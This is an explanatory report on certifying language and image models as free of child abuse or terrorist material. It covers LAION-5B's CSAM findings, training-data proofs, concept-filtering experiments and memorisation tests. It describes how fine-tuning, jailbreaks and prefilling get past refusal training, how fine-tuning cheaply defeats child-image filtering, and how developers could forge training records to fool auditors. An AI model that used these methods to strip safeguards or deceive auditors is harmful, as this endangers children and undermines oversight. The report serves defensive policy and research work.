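# Certifying that a language model is free of prohibited content, and whether fine-tuning defeats the certificate

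## What a certificate could say about a model

A language model is a computer program that writes text one word fragment at a time by predicting what is likely to come next. Lawmakers, child-safety groups and counter-terrorism groups want assurance that such a model contains no child sexual abuse material (CSAM) or terrorist material and cannot produce any. A certificate would be a checkable statement by a developer, an outside tester or a public authority that a particular model meets a stated standard on prohibited content, meaning material that the law forbids people to make, hold or share. The assurance it can give depends on how the model acquired its abilities and who controls the machine it runs on.

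### Weights and the stages of training

Models differ mostly in their weights, which the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) defines as the parameters that determine how the model generates outputs. The weights are numbers, billions of them in a large model, and a downloadable model is little more than a file of these numbers plus some standard code to run it. Nobody can read sentences in the file or search it for the title of a banned book, so people mostly have to run the model and look at its outputs to find out what it has retained.

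Developers set the weights in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts each next fragment of a very large body of text, and after each prediction an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next fragment slightly more probable. Over trillions of fragments, the model learns grammar, facts and the conventions of different genres. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage, and that knowledge is hard to remove once learned. This is the argument for training-data filtering, which removes chosen material before pretraining starts.

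Refusal training comes later and is much shorter. The developer trains the model on examples of requests it should decline, together with suitable refusals. Most of the knowledge stays where it was, and what changes is the response to a request. (Unlearning, a separate technique, tries to take the knowledge itself out of a finished model.)

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Companies use it to make a general model better at specific tasks, such as answering insurance queries. It adjusts the model's weights in the same way as the original training. Refusal training is itself a kind of fine-tuning, which the developer does first, and anyone who has the resulting weights can train them further toward different behavior. They can also leave the original file unchanged and train an adapter, a small separate file of changes that the software applies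 when it loads the model.

### Hosted and local use

Most people use language models that run on a company's servers, where the company can screen requests and answers, keep logs, close accounts and replace a model that turns out badly. Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's return to an earlier version of GPT-4o in April 2025, after outside evaluators found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.

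An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, and a person who runs it on their own computer escapes all of those controls. The developer can ship a content filter with the weights, but the user can switch it off, and the developer has no logs to read. The developer also cannot recall the model. Casper and colleagues counted more than three million downloads a month of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, and OpenAI cannot reliably stop people from using and sharing those copies. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that everything a developer does before release matters more because the release is irreversible. A certificate for an open-weight model has to be right on the day of release, and it can rest only on the weights, because the developer cannot rely on filters or logs afterward.

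A local user can try to get prohibited content from a model in three main ways. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. Prefilling means writing the first words of the model's answer, which the model then continues. A hosted service can forbid prefilling, but a local user controls all the text that enters the model, including the model's side of the conversation. Fine-tuning, the most powerful of the three, changes the model's weights.

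Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic CSAM, and that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. The number of these text models shows that removing safeguards is routine, but not how often anyone uses the modified models to produce CSAM or terrorist writing.

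### Four claims

"Free of prohibited content" can mean at least four things, and a certificate would have to state which. From weakest to strongest:

1. The data claim: no prohibited item was in the training data.
2. The weights claim: no one can recover a prohibited item from the weights.
3. The test claim: the model did not produce prohibited content when testers tried to get it.
4. The resistance claim: no one can make the model produce prohibited content at a cost they could bear.

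Suppose the developer of an open-weight model called Heron compares every training document with a complete list of banned publications and deletes the matches. The data claim then holds. But the remaining data includes newspapers, court judgments and academic articles that lawfully quote a banned terrorist manual. Together, the quotations cover nearly all of the manual, and they appear many times in the data. When prompted with the manual's first line, Heron continues to the last, so the weights claim fails.

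The developer removes the quotations and retrains Heron from scratch, and nobody can recover the manual anymore. But when a tester asks for a new manual of the same kind, Heron composes one from ordinary textbooks and news reports, so the test claim fails. Something similar could happen with sexual writing about children, since a model can combine subjects that no single training document combined. How far this goes in practice is unsettled. Casper and colleagues list as an open problem whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from harmless data that a filter has approved.

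So the developer adds refusal training. The testers return with 10,000 requests and Heron refuses all of them, so the test claim holds. The developer then releases Heron to the public. Within days, a stranger fine-tunes a copy on a few hundred examples of compliant answers. The resistance claim fails because the copy now writes whatever its owner asks for.

The claims are ordered by how much each would reassure a worried legislator. This order does not mean that one claim implies the next, so each needs its own evidence. For example, a model might have been trained on one banned page once during pretraining and retained nothing that anyone could extract. The data claim would then be false and the weights claim true.

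For the data claim, that evidence concerns what went into training. Gupta (2024), in *LAION and the Challenges of Preventing AI-Generated CSAM*, written after researchers found CSAM in a large public image dataset, suggests zero-knowledge proofs of training. These are cryptographic procedures that could let a developer convince an auditor that a model was not trained on known items of CSAM, without opening up a closed model. Gupta also proposes automated checks that the weights hold no memorised CSAM, using databases such as PhotoDNA (a system for recognising known abuse images), and verification that models cannot create synthetic CSAM. The three proposals correspond to the data claim, the weights claim and, if the third is read strictly, the resistance claim. The first two depend on lists of known items, so they would not cover uncatalogued material. All three were written with image models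 in mind.

The test claim covers only a sample of requests. Suppose each request has the same small chance *p* of drawing out prohibited content. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* requests is then (1 − *p*)^*n*, and setting that to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Heron's 10,000 clean refusals are therefore compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a failure rate of about 3 in 10,000. The rate in real use could be higher, because this calculation assumes that users ask the kind of thing the testers asked, while an attacker looks for requests the testers missed. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also reports that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

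The claim about resistance depends on the qualifier "at a cost they could bear". Casper and colleagues say that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that the realistic aim is to make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently onerous. Without the qualifier, the claim would be false for any capable general-purpose model. To be usable, it needs figures for tamper resistance, showing how much data, computing and skill an attacker needs to defeat the safeguard, and a judgement about who is likely to have that much.

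### What the law prohibits

In all four claims, "prohibited" means prohibited by law, and the law differs by country, by medium and sometimes by what the person holding the material intends to do with it.

British law on child abuse material is mainly about images. The *Protection of Children Act 1978* makes it an offence to take, make, distribute or show an indecent photograph or "pseudo-photograph" of a child. A pseudo-photograph is any image that appears to be a photograph, however it was made, so the term clearly covers photorealistic AI output. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), the public prosecutor for England and Wales, lists further offences of possessing indecent photographs and of possessing certain non-photographic images, such as drawings and cartoons.

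The law on written material is patchier. It is a crime to possess a "paedophile manual", meaning any item that contains advice or guidance about abusing children sexually, and this can include text. The main law covering stories and fantasies is the Obscene Publications Act 1959. The CPS's guidance, *Obscene Publications*, cites a 2012 appeal case, R v Gavin Smith, in which the court applied the Act to an explicit internet conversation about young children and treated a single recipient as enough for publication. The Act makes it an offence to publish obscene material or to hold it for publication for gain, but not merely to possess it.

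Canada's *Criminal Code* (1985), in the version current to November 2026, defines child sexual abuse and exploitation material to include any written material whose dominant characteristic is the description, for a sexual purpose, of unlawful sexual activity with a person under 18, as well as text that advocates or counsels such activity. Making it carries up to 14 years in prison and possessing it up to 10, with a defence for legitimate purposes such as science, medicine, education or art that pose no undue risk to minors. A text that a local model writes for its owner alone could therefore be illegal to make and keep in Canada but fall outside the British obscenity offence. For a text model that people will download everywhere, a certificate would be better based on something like the Canadian definition than on the British one.

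Terrorist material raises a different problem, because whether it is illegal can depend on who has it and why. The *Terrorism Act 2000* makes it an offence to collect, possess or view online information of a kind likely to be useful to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism. A reasonable excuse is a defence, and the Act gives journalism and academic research as examples. The *Terrorism Act 2006* makes it an offence to distribute publications that encourage terrorism or help people commit it, if the distributor intends that effect or is reckless about it. Whether something is a terrorist publication depends on its contents as a whole and the circumstances in which it is distributed. Both offences carry up to 15 years in prison. A test that looks only at a model's output cannot distinguish lawful from criminal use, since a historian may lawfully hold the same text that would be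 criminal for someone planning an attack to possess. A certifier would have to write its own standard, with named publications or defined categories, and accept that it will not match the offences exactly.

Since 1995, Britain's *Protection of Children Act 1978* has treated stored data "capable of conversion into a photograph" as a photograph. Read broadly, that might cover the model itself, if someone can regenerate an image from its weights. The government evidently does not read it so broadly, because its May 2026 factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes models fine-tuned to make CSAM as not currently illegal. Gupta reached a similar view of American law, under which weights probably do not count as a "visual depiction".

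The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* closes the gap in British law by making it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a "CSA image-generator", punishable by up to five years in prison. Those sections were not yet in force in the August 2026 text. The offence covers programs and electronic information, which is broad enough to include a file of weights, but only if they are made or adapted for creating such images. It does not cover a model adapted to write abusive text. According to the factsheet, the offence is not aimed at developers of general models. German law may be stricter towards them. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026) concludes that individuals responsible for a model can in some circumstances be liable for supporting a user's offence, depending partly on the model's purpose and content moderation.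 The paper's analysis covers only realistic images.

### Tying a certificate to a file

A certificate for "Heron" is of little use if any file can carry the name. The standard way to identify the exact file is a cryptographic hash, a calculation that turns a file into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used version, gives 64 characters. The same file always yields the same string, changing a single digit in the file yields a different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same string. The certifier prints the string on the certificate, and anyone who downloads the model can repeat the calculation and check that the strings match, without trusting the website that supplied the file.

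This differs from the hash matching that online platforms use against CSAM. The Society for Computers & Law's *Ofcom raises the bar on tackling child sexual abuse material* explains that platforms' software compares uploads with digital fingerprints of known illegal material. Image fingerprints of the PhotoDNA type are designed to match even after an image is resized or recompressed, whereas a cryptographic hash changes if the file changes at all.

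That strictness is useful, because a fine-tuned copy of Heron has a different hash and cannot pass as the certified model. It also excludes harmless copies. People who run large models at home often use compressed versions, with the weights rounded to fewer digits so that they fit in memory, and every such version is a new file that would need its own entry on the certificate. (The EU's ban uses a looser boundary, "significant technical modification".)

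A matching hash also doesn't guarantee that the model will behave as it did when it was certified. Jailbreaks and prefilling can change its behavior without altering the file, and so can an adapter loaded alongside the certified weights. The data, weights and test claims describe the file as the developer issued it. Only the resistance claim covers what other people can turn that file into, so it matters most for local use and is the hardest to support.

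Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, base their approach to certification on aviation. The US aviation regulator gives one approval to an aircraft's design and another to the manufacture of duplicates. For software, the second approval takes almost no work, since digital copies are identical and a hash can confirm this. The comparison breaks down after delivery, because nobody can withdraw a downloaded file from use the way a regulator can ground an aircraft.

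### Who issues one now

As of December 2026, a brief search of the web and the news found no public body that certifies language models as free of CSAM or terrorist content, though such a search is weak evidence that none exists. The nearest public scheme accredits detection tools. Ofcom's *Technology accreditation feasibility study report* describes how the British communications regulator can require online platforms and search services to use technology that meets minimum standards of accuracy in dealing with terrorism or child abuse content. A language model would not qualify for this accreditation by being free of such content.

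In *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) announces a safety protocol written with the child-safety organisation Thorn. The protocol sets out practical steps for AI developers and for services that host models. Following these steps would not give a developer a certificate, though new UK legislation will let authorised organisations test models for CSAM under strict conditions.

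## Clean training data: LAION-5B and the experiment that filtered out children

Most large developers keep their training data private, so outsiders can rarely check a claim that it contains nothing prohibited. The best-known exception is LAION-5B, a public dataset from the non-profit organisation LAION. Developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion, a popular open-weight image generator. The dataset has more than 5.85 billion entries (LAION, 2023). Each entry links to a picture on the public web, so anyone who trains a model on LAION-5B must first download the pictures. Entries also include a caption, the picture's dimensions and some automatic scores, such as an estimate of how likely the picture is to be pornographic.

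### How researchers searched LAION-5B

In December 2023, Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, reported many hundreds of known CSAM images in the dataset. Thiel, who was chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, needed ways to identify the images without seeing them because, as he told Hendrix (2023) in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, researchers may not go looking for child abuse images and must report any they come across.

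Thiel began by matching perceptual hashes, which are image fingerprints that can still match after a picture is resized. Typical software shrinks the picture, discards the colour, divides it into a grid and records how the brightness changes across each square as a list of numbers. An altered copy gives nearly the same list, so the software reports a match when two lists differ by less than a set amount. Thiel sent links to Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which fetched each picture and compared its fingerprint with those of known abuse images. The service accepted about five requests a second by default. At that speed the whole dataset would have taken 37 years, so he started with the entries that LAION had scored as most likely to be pornographic.

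Staff at the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), who have permission to view such material, checked the matches. Thiel then used the confirmed images to find more. LAION-5B comes with a mathematical summary of each picture's content, which places pictures of similar subjects near each other. Thiel looked up the nearest neighbours of each confirmed image and sent those to PhotoDNA as well. The human check mattered because a false match would have filled the next batch with unrelated pictures. MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* reports that 27 matches in one part of the dataset led to 2,773 new candidates.

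PhotoDNA can confirm only images that somebody has already catalogued, so Thiel also used a classifier from Thorn, a model trained on labelled examples to estimate the probability that a picture is CSAM. The classifier can flag new pictures, but it misses some abuse images and flags some innocent ones. Its operator chooses the score above which a picture counts as suspect, and a lower threshold catches more abuse images but also flags more innocent ones. Thiel passed the highest-scoring pictures to C3P. He also compared the exact cryptographic fingerprints in LAION's records with a list from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for reports of such material.

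404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* reports 3,226 suspected images, of which outside experts confirmed 1,008. The true number was almost certainly higher, because about 30% of the links that Thiel checked were already dead, and developers who downloaded the data earlier may have trained on pictures that nobody can now examine. Thiel told Hendrix his gut feeling was that the real total could be two to five times what he had found. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* lists mainstream social media and popular adult sites among the sources, so LAION could not have avoided the problem by skipping a few notorious websites.

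### Cleaning the dataset

LAION had filtered the data before its first release, using an image-recognition model and a list of keywords. Thiel thought some of the keywords made little sense, such as "underaged", a legal concept that an image model is unlikely to have learned. He believed LAION could have removed every known item while assembling the data, with help from a child-safety organisation.

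LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023. Publishing a cleaned version was risky because anyone who compared it with the old one could see which links had been removed and use them to find abuse images. LAION (2024) describes the cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, which omits 2,236 links that matched lists from C3P, Thiel and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds and removes CSAM online. To hide which links these were, LAION also removed roughly 65 million other, mostly harmless entries, about 1.1% of the total, that had high pornography scores and suspicious captions.

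LAION checked the links without opening them. It already had exact fingerprints of the pictures, stored as a precaution against data tampering, and it compared these with 16.2 million fingerprints from IWF and C3P. It calls 2,236 an upper bound on the number of links to potential CSAM, since many of them are probably dead. But the bound covers only material that the organisations knew about in July 2024, and it could miss some of that too, because a known abuse image that a website had resized would have a different exact fingerprint and match nothing on the lists. At most, someone could certify that no remaining entry in Re-LAION-5B matched particular lists on a particular date.

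Companies with private data face the same limit. NDTV Profit's *Amazon Found High Volume Of Child Sex Abuse Material* reports that Amazon detected hundreds of thousands of suspected items in its AI training data during 2025 and removed them before training. Amazon found them by comparing the data with a database of known abuse images, so the scan could not have revealed new ones. Other large technology companies together made only "a handful of reports". Their data may have been cleaner, or they may have found less because they scanned less thoroughly. A low count is therefore poor evidence of clean data unless the certificate also states how the company searched.

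Even the data used to build detectors can contain abuse images. In *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection reports nearly 680 known or suspected images of abuse and other harmful material involving minors in NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 pictures that researchers use to develop nudity detectors. The centre did not search NudeNet for abuse images that were new to the centre.

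### Proving which data went into a model

Even if a developer has a dataset that passed every check, an outsider still needs to know that the developer trained the model on this dataset and on nothing else. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) called this problem "proof of training data" and offered a partial solution in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. The developer gives an auditor the data, the code and a series of checkpoints (copies of the weights from successive points in training). The auditor tests whether this record could be genuine.

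One test is to repeat part of the training. The auditor starts from a checkpoint, trains on the data that supposedly came next, and checks whether the result is close to the following checkpoint. The two will not be identical, because hardware introduces small random differences. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so the auditor repeats only a few segments.

A cheaper test relies on the tendency of models to remember recent material best. Let *L*(*d*, *W*) be the loss of a model with weights *W* on a passage *d*, which measures how badly the model predicts that passage. Choi and colleagues define memorisation as

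*M*(*d*, *W*) = average loss on passages outside the training data − *L*(*d*, *W*).

If the developer trained on *d* between two checkpoints, *M* should jump from the first to the second. Choi and colleagues observed such jumps in the small language models GPT-2 and Pythia. An auditor who samples passages from every segment can therefore estimate how much of the claimed data the developer skipped. The checks can add as little as 1.3% to the computing used in training.

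A dishonest developer might instead work backwards from the finished weights, choosing starting weights or inventing data that would push the model toward them. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) describes how, if a model has two plausible training records and an example appears in only one, the developer can present the other and in effect hide that the model was trained on that example. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues make the developer commit in advance to a random seed that fixes the starting weights and the order of the data.

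*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust to supply training data, warns that a developer could use a simpler trick, training on a private dataset first and the approved one afterwards. Open-weight models make this a practical concern even without cheating, because many developers start from another company's weights. A certificate for the new model would have to cover the old model's data too.

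These checks are too coarse for CSAM. Choi and colleagues say that any efficient method is nearly certain to miss a false record that differs from the true one in only a few data points. LAION removed about one entry in 2.6 million because its link matched abuse lists. An auditor who repeats a random 1% of the training has a 99% chance of skipping the segment in which a particular banned image appeared. Even if the auditor repeats that segment, the image might change the weights by less than hardware noise does.

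*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists, as a problem for future research, how to prove that a developer did *not* train on a given item. It also notes that Choi and colleagues' method does not work when the developer cannot know all the data beforehand, as in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from feedback on its own attempts.

The auditor in this scheme sees the developer's data and weights, which companies are reluctant to reveal. Zero-knowledge proofs, which Gupta suggested for CSAM, could make an audit possible without revealing them. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which the developer first publishes sealed commitments to a dataset and a set of weights, then proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. Auditors can later request any calculation on the sealed data. They could ask how many items match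 a list of known CSAM and receive the number with a proof that it is correct. For known material, that would be close to an ideal certificate of the data claim.

The obstacle is the time a proof takes. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, report that an earlier system took about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a modest image network. At that rate, a run of 100,000 steps would take almost three years to prove, and today's language models are far larger. Liang and colleagues consider it impractical to prove every step for such models, so in their system the developer commits to the finished weights, the auditor chooses test passages, and the developer proves how well the model predicts them. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion.

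An auditor could use this to look for signs that a model has memorised a banned passage, but that would be evidence about the weights claim and only slight evidence about the data. *ZKPROV* (2025) is closer to the data claim because it ties a language model to an authorised dataset. It does this without proving every step, and reports needing much less computation. But evidence that a developer used approved data is weaker than evidence that it used nothing else. For a large private model, the data claim still depends mostly on trusting the developer's records.

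### Why removing CSAM is not enough

Even a perfect certificate that the training data contains no CSAM would not show that the model can't produce it. American law defines CSAM as a visual depiction of sexually explicit conduct involving someone under 18. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev et al., 2025) splits this into two concepts, a child and sexual conduct. An image model can learn each from separate, legal pictures and then combine them, as it might draw an astronaut on a horse without having seen one.

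Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), written with the organisation All Tech Is Human, recommends that developers of open models, besides removing CSAM, try to keep children out of image, video and audio datasets that contain adult sexual content. Companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow the recommendations. Creţu and colleagues tested whether filtering out children works.

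The experiment filtered out children rather than sexual content because "child" is easier to define. An earlier team had tried removing all people, which would be safer, but a model that cannot draw people is much less useful than any commercial one.

### The security game

Creţu and colleagues measured protection with a security game, a method borrowed from cryptography. The attacker picks a way to modify the model (or leaves it alone) and a way to write prompts. Each round consists of drawing a prompt and random starting noise, generating an image and judging whether it is what the attacker wanted. The attacker's goal can include a certain age, a photographic style or the likeness of a particular person.

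Let *r* be the chance of winning a single round. By the same reasoning as for Heron's 10,000 refusals, the chance of at least one win in *n* independent rounds is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*. An attacker who wants to succeed with probability α needs the smallest *n* for which

1 − (1 − *r*)^*n* ≥ α.

If *r* = 0.2, so that one image in five succeeds, and α = 0.95, the condition becomes 0.8^*n* ≤ 0.05, or *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.8 ≈ 13.4. The attacker therefore needs 14 tries, which give a 95.6% chance of success, compared with 94.5% for 13.

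The attacker's total time is the time needed to modify the model plus the number of tries multiplied by the time per try. A developer can set a minimum for this total, and Creţu and colleagues give 20 years as an example. At ten seconds a try, an attacker could make about 63 million tries in 20 years, so *r* would have to be below roughly one in 21 million. For an open-weight model, the developer has to make the modification itself difficult, and it should take about as much effort as training a new model from scratch.

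This can put a figure on the resistance claim, but only for attackers whose methods somebody has tested. Creţu and colleagues say that current theory cannot prove a model secure against every method, and nobody can try every prompt.

### Finding the children

A developer who wants to remove pictures of children from a dataset of billions has to find them automatically. Creţu and colleagues compared more than 20 detectors on about 12,000 pictures with human labels. The detectors estimated ages from faces, answered questions about the picture, searched the caption for words, or used a language model to interpret the caption. The best one combined the picture and the caption. In one dataset, it caught 93.9% of the pictures of children but also flagged 35% of the pictures without children. In the other dataset, the highest detection rate was 92.4%.

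A filter that misses 6% of the children in a dataset of billions of pictures leaves millions of pictures of children behind. Checking a dataset that size one picture at a time would also take between 10 and 476 years with the leading methods. A company with many processors could work much faster, but the most accurate method on the second dataset relied on paid services that may not allow this.

### What the filtered models could still do

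The team then trained image generators from scratch on two datasets. CC3M is a general collection with carefully edited captions, and LAION-Face contains pictures in which software detected a human face. For each dataset, they trained one model on all the data and another on the filtered data, and kept the rest of the process the same. To save computation, they reused existing components for interpreting text and encoding images, as developers commonly do.

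Generating CSAM for research would be unethical and illegal, so the experiment tried to generate images of a child wearing glasses instead. Glasses stand in for sexual content because they change how a person looks and the model can learn about them from pictures of adults. Human raters judged whether each image showed a child wearing glasses.

| | CC3M | LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures before filtering | 2.3 million | 34.3 million |
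| Children the filter caught | 93.9% | 87.3% |
| Pictures of children left (estimate) | 9,800 | 519,000 |
| Tries needed after filtering | 12 | 9 |
| Tries needed with an automated prompt search | 9 | 7 |
| Extra tries, compared with the unfiltered model, after fine-tuning | 1 | 0 |

"Tries needed" means the number that gives a 95% chance of at least one success. Twelve tries correspond to a success rate of 22% to 24% per image, far higher than one in 21 million.

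Filtering did make raters significantly less confident that a model's images showed a child wearing glasses. When they did see one, the child looked seven to eight years older than in the unfiltered models' images. Offenders have preferences about age, so a model that mostly draws older teenagers may be less useful to some of them.

Fine-tuning removed most of this protection. The team trained the filtered models further on 1,000 ordinary pictures of children, without selecting for glasses, assuming the models had already learned the concept of glasses. This training took 16 minutes on one graphics processor. The fine-tuned LAION-Face model then needed no more tries than the unfiltered one, and the CC3M model needed one more. The age gap shrank to about three years. In a separate test, the team adapted models to the likeness of a particular child and found no significant difference between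 filtered and unfiltered models.

To test whether a better filter would have held, Creţu and colleagues needed a concept that was wholly absent from a model's training data. They chose Sprigatito, a cat-like Pokémon character that appeared in November 2022, after Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained. No prompt they tried could produce it. After fine-tuning on 200 pictures, the model drew Sprigatito wearing glasses in 87 of 100 attempts. The name contains the Spanish word for "kitten", which might have helped, so they repeated the test with the letters scrambled. This time they also had to fine-tune the component that interprets text, and the model succeeded in 85 of 100 attempts. The model's remaining general knowledge, in this case of cats and cartoons, was enough for it to learn the missing concept through fine-tuning.

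They conclude that filtering gives limited protection to models that stay on a company's servers, and none to open-weight models. A certificate that covered only the training data would therefore give a legislator very little information about what someone could make with the model on their own computer.

### The cost in generality

Filtering out images of children also removes much of what appears around them. The filtered LAION-Face model had more trouble generating playgrounds. Its pictures of women and mothers looked more like paintings, and mothers looked older in both filtered models' pictures. A standard measure of overall image quality barely changed, so a developer who checked only that measure would probably have missed these effects.

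Some of the damage came from removing pictures that the detector had flagged by mistake. Creţu and colleagues tried again with filters that made fewer such mistakes. This fixed two of the problems in the LAION-Face model, but the CC3M model now drew fewer playgrounds and more stylised mothers. They expect a model trained on a larger dataset to draw related subjects more easily, although the bias in how it draws them would probably remain.

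### How much the experiment settles

Creţu and colleagues trained their models on far fewer pictures than commercial developers use. They argue that this makes filtering look more effective than it would be at commercial scale, since the same filter leaves more children behind in a larger dataset, and they point out that the model trained on more data needed fewer tries. That comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the filter also caught a smaller share of the children in the larger dataset. The concern about dataset size applies less to the Sprigatito test, which used Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose developers could draw on a dataset of billions of pictures.

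Using a stand-in is a more serious limitation. Most of the images showed faces and clothed people, while CSAM involves bodies and poses that may be easier or harder for a model to combine, and nobody can lawfully run the direct comparison. The exact number of tries is therefore weak evidence about real CSAM. The finding about fine-tuning is more likely to hold, because it agrees with the Sprigatito result and because offenders already fine-tune models.

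The experiment also tested filtering alone, whereas a hosted service could combine it with checks on prompts and images and limits on how often a user can try. Creţu and colleagues leave that combination for future work, though they doubt that small obstacles would deter people who already break the law and can open several accounts.

Thorn is more optimistic. It rates both removing CSAM and separating children from adult sexual content as having "significant" impact, and says both measures make it harder to misuse a model directly or to fine-tune it for misuse. Creţu and colleagues' results modestly support the claim about direct misuse but count against the claim about fine-tuning.

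Thorn has other reasons for wanting clean data, which the experiment did not test. Filtering reduces the risk that a model will reproduce the abuse of a real child, or give abusive images to someone who typed an innocent prompt. The Stanford report, quoted by 404 Media, adds that repeated copies of an image can reinforce a model's depiction of a specific victim. Pressure to act is also growing, because IWF found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. These are good reasons to make clean data a condition of any certificate, but they do not make it evidence that the model cannot produce such material.

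### From images to text

The work on proof of training data applies most directly to language models, because Choi and colleagues ran their experiments on them. Hash matching needs some changes, because an exact fingerprint no longer matches a document once somebody adds a comma. Software can instead search for long runs of identical words, which lets it find a banned manual inside a longer web page. As with images, this works only for texts that someone has catalogued. Detecting a new abusive story would require a classifier that could distinguish it from a survivor's memoir, a court judgment or a serious novel.

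The combination problem is probably worse in text. Thorn asks developers to remove text that promotes sexual interest in children, along with grooming and extortion messages, but its advice to separate children from adult sexual content does not extend to text. That separation would be hard because children appear throughout fiction, news, law and medicine, often in the same books as adult sexuality. A language model trained only on text that never mentions children would be of little use for ordinary work. So the strongest filter that child-safety groups recommend for images has no practical equivalent for text, and a general language model will learn about both subjects.

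The figures of 12 tries and 93.9% come from particular image models and should not appear in a certificate for a text model. The formula for the number of tries still applies if the tries are independent and someone has measured *r* for the text model.

How far the fine-tuning result applies probably depends on the material. Writing an abusive story takes little specialised knowledge, so a model that can write fiction has already learned most of what is required, much as Stable Diffusion could already generate cats and cartoons. A terrorist manual depends more on technical details that a filter could remove, and filtering text about biology has made some language models considerably harder to retrain for harmful uses.

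## Whether the weights hold a copy: measuring memorised books

Anyone with an open-weight model can test its weights, even if the developer never reveals the training data. The usual test for a known text is to give the model the opening and see whether it continues word for word. Researchers have developed this test furthest for copyrighted books, because authors are suing AI companies and courts want to know whether the models contain the authors' work. The weights claim raises the same question about a banned manual or an abusive story.

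### Extraction probability

A language model gives every token (a word or a fragment of one) in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the software then picks one, usually with some randomness. To test a known passage, an examiner splits it into a prefix and a suffix. The extraction probability is the chance that the model, given the prefix, writes the whole suffix exactly:

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

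Here *p*₁ is the probability the model assigns to the first token of the suffix, *p*₂ is the probability it assigns to the second token given the first, and so on.

Because *P* is the product of the token probabilities, it can be small even when each token is likely. If the model gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 0.98, then *P* = 0.98^50 ≈ 0.36, and it will reproduce the passage about once in three attempts. At 0.9 per token, *P* = 0.9^50 ≈ 0.005, or about once in 200 attempts. Even 0.005 is very high for a passage of this length, because many different words could come next in ordinary prose. A model that assigns such high probabilities across 50 tokens was almost certainly trained on the passage.

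The examiner feeds the whole passage into the model, and a single pass gives the probability of each actual token. The test therefore takes little compute, and nobody has to generate banned text.

*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues) proposed this measure as an improvement on a yes-or-no test, which takes the model's most likely token at each step and checks whether the result matches the original text. The older test can miss a lot of memorised text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. Llama 1 13B, a Meta model with 13 billion weights, produces the exact text about one time in seven, but the older test misses this because the model's most likely continuation differs slightly from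 the book.

### How much of a book a model can hold

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. The sample came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers used for training. The team drew half at random and chose the rest to include popular titles, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta.

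Each test used a 100-token passage from a book, with the first 50 tokens as the prefix and the other 50 as the suffix. Each new passage started ten characters after the previous one, so *The Great Gatsby* yielded about 27,000 overlapping passages. A passage counted as extracted if the model had at least a 0.1% probability of generating the suffix from the prefix, which requires an average of about 87% per token. Coverage is the share of the book's characters that fall inside at least one extracted suffix.

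Most of the models had memorised little of most of the books, but there were exceptions. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised essentially all of *1984*, and its coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* was 96.3%. The table shows how coverage changes with a stricter threshold. *Sandman Slim* is a novel by one of the authors who sued Meta.

| Model | Book | Coverage at 1% or more | At 10% or more | At 50% or more |
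|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

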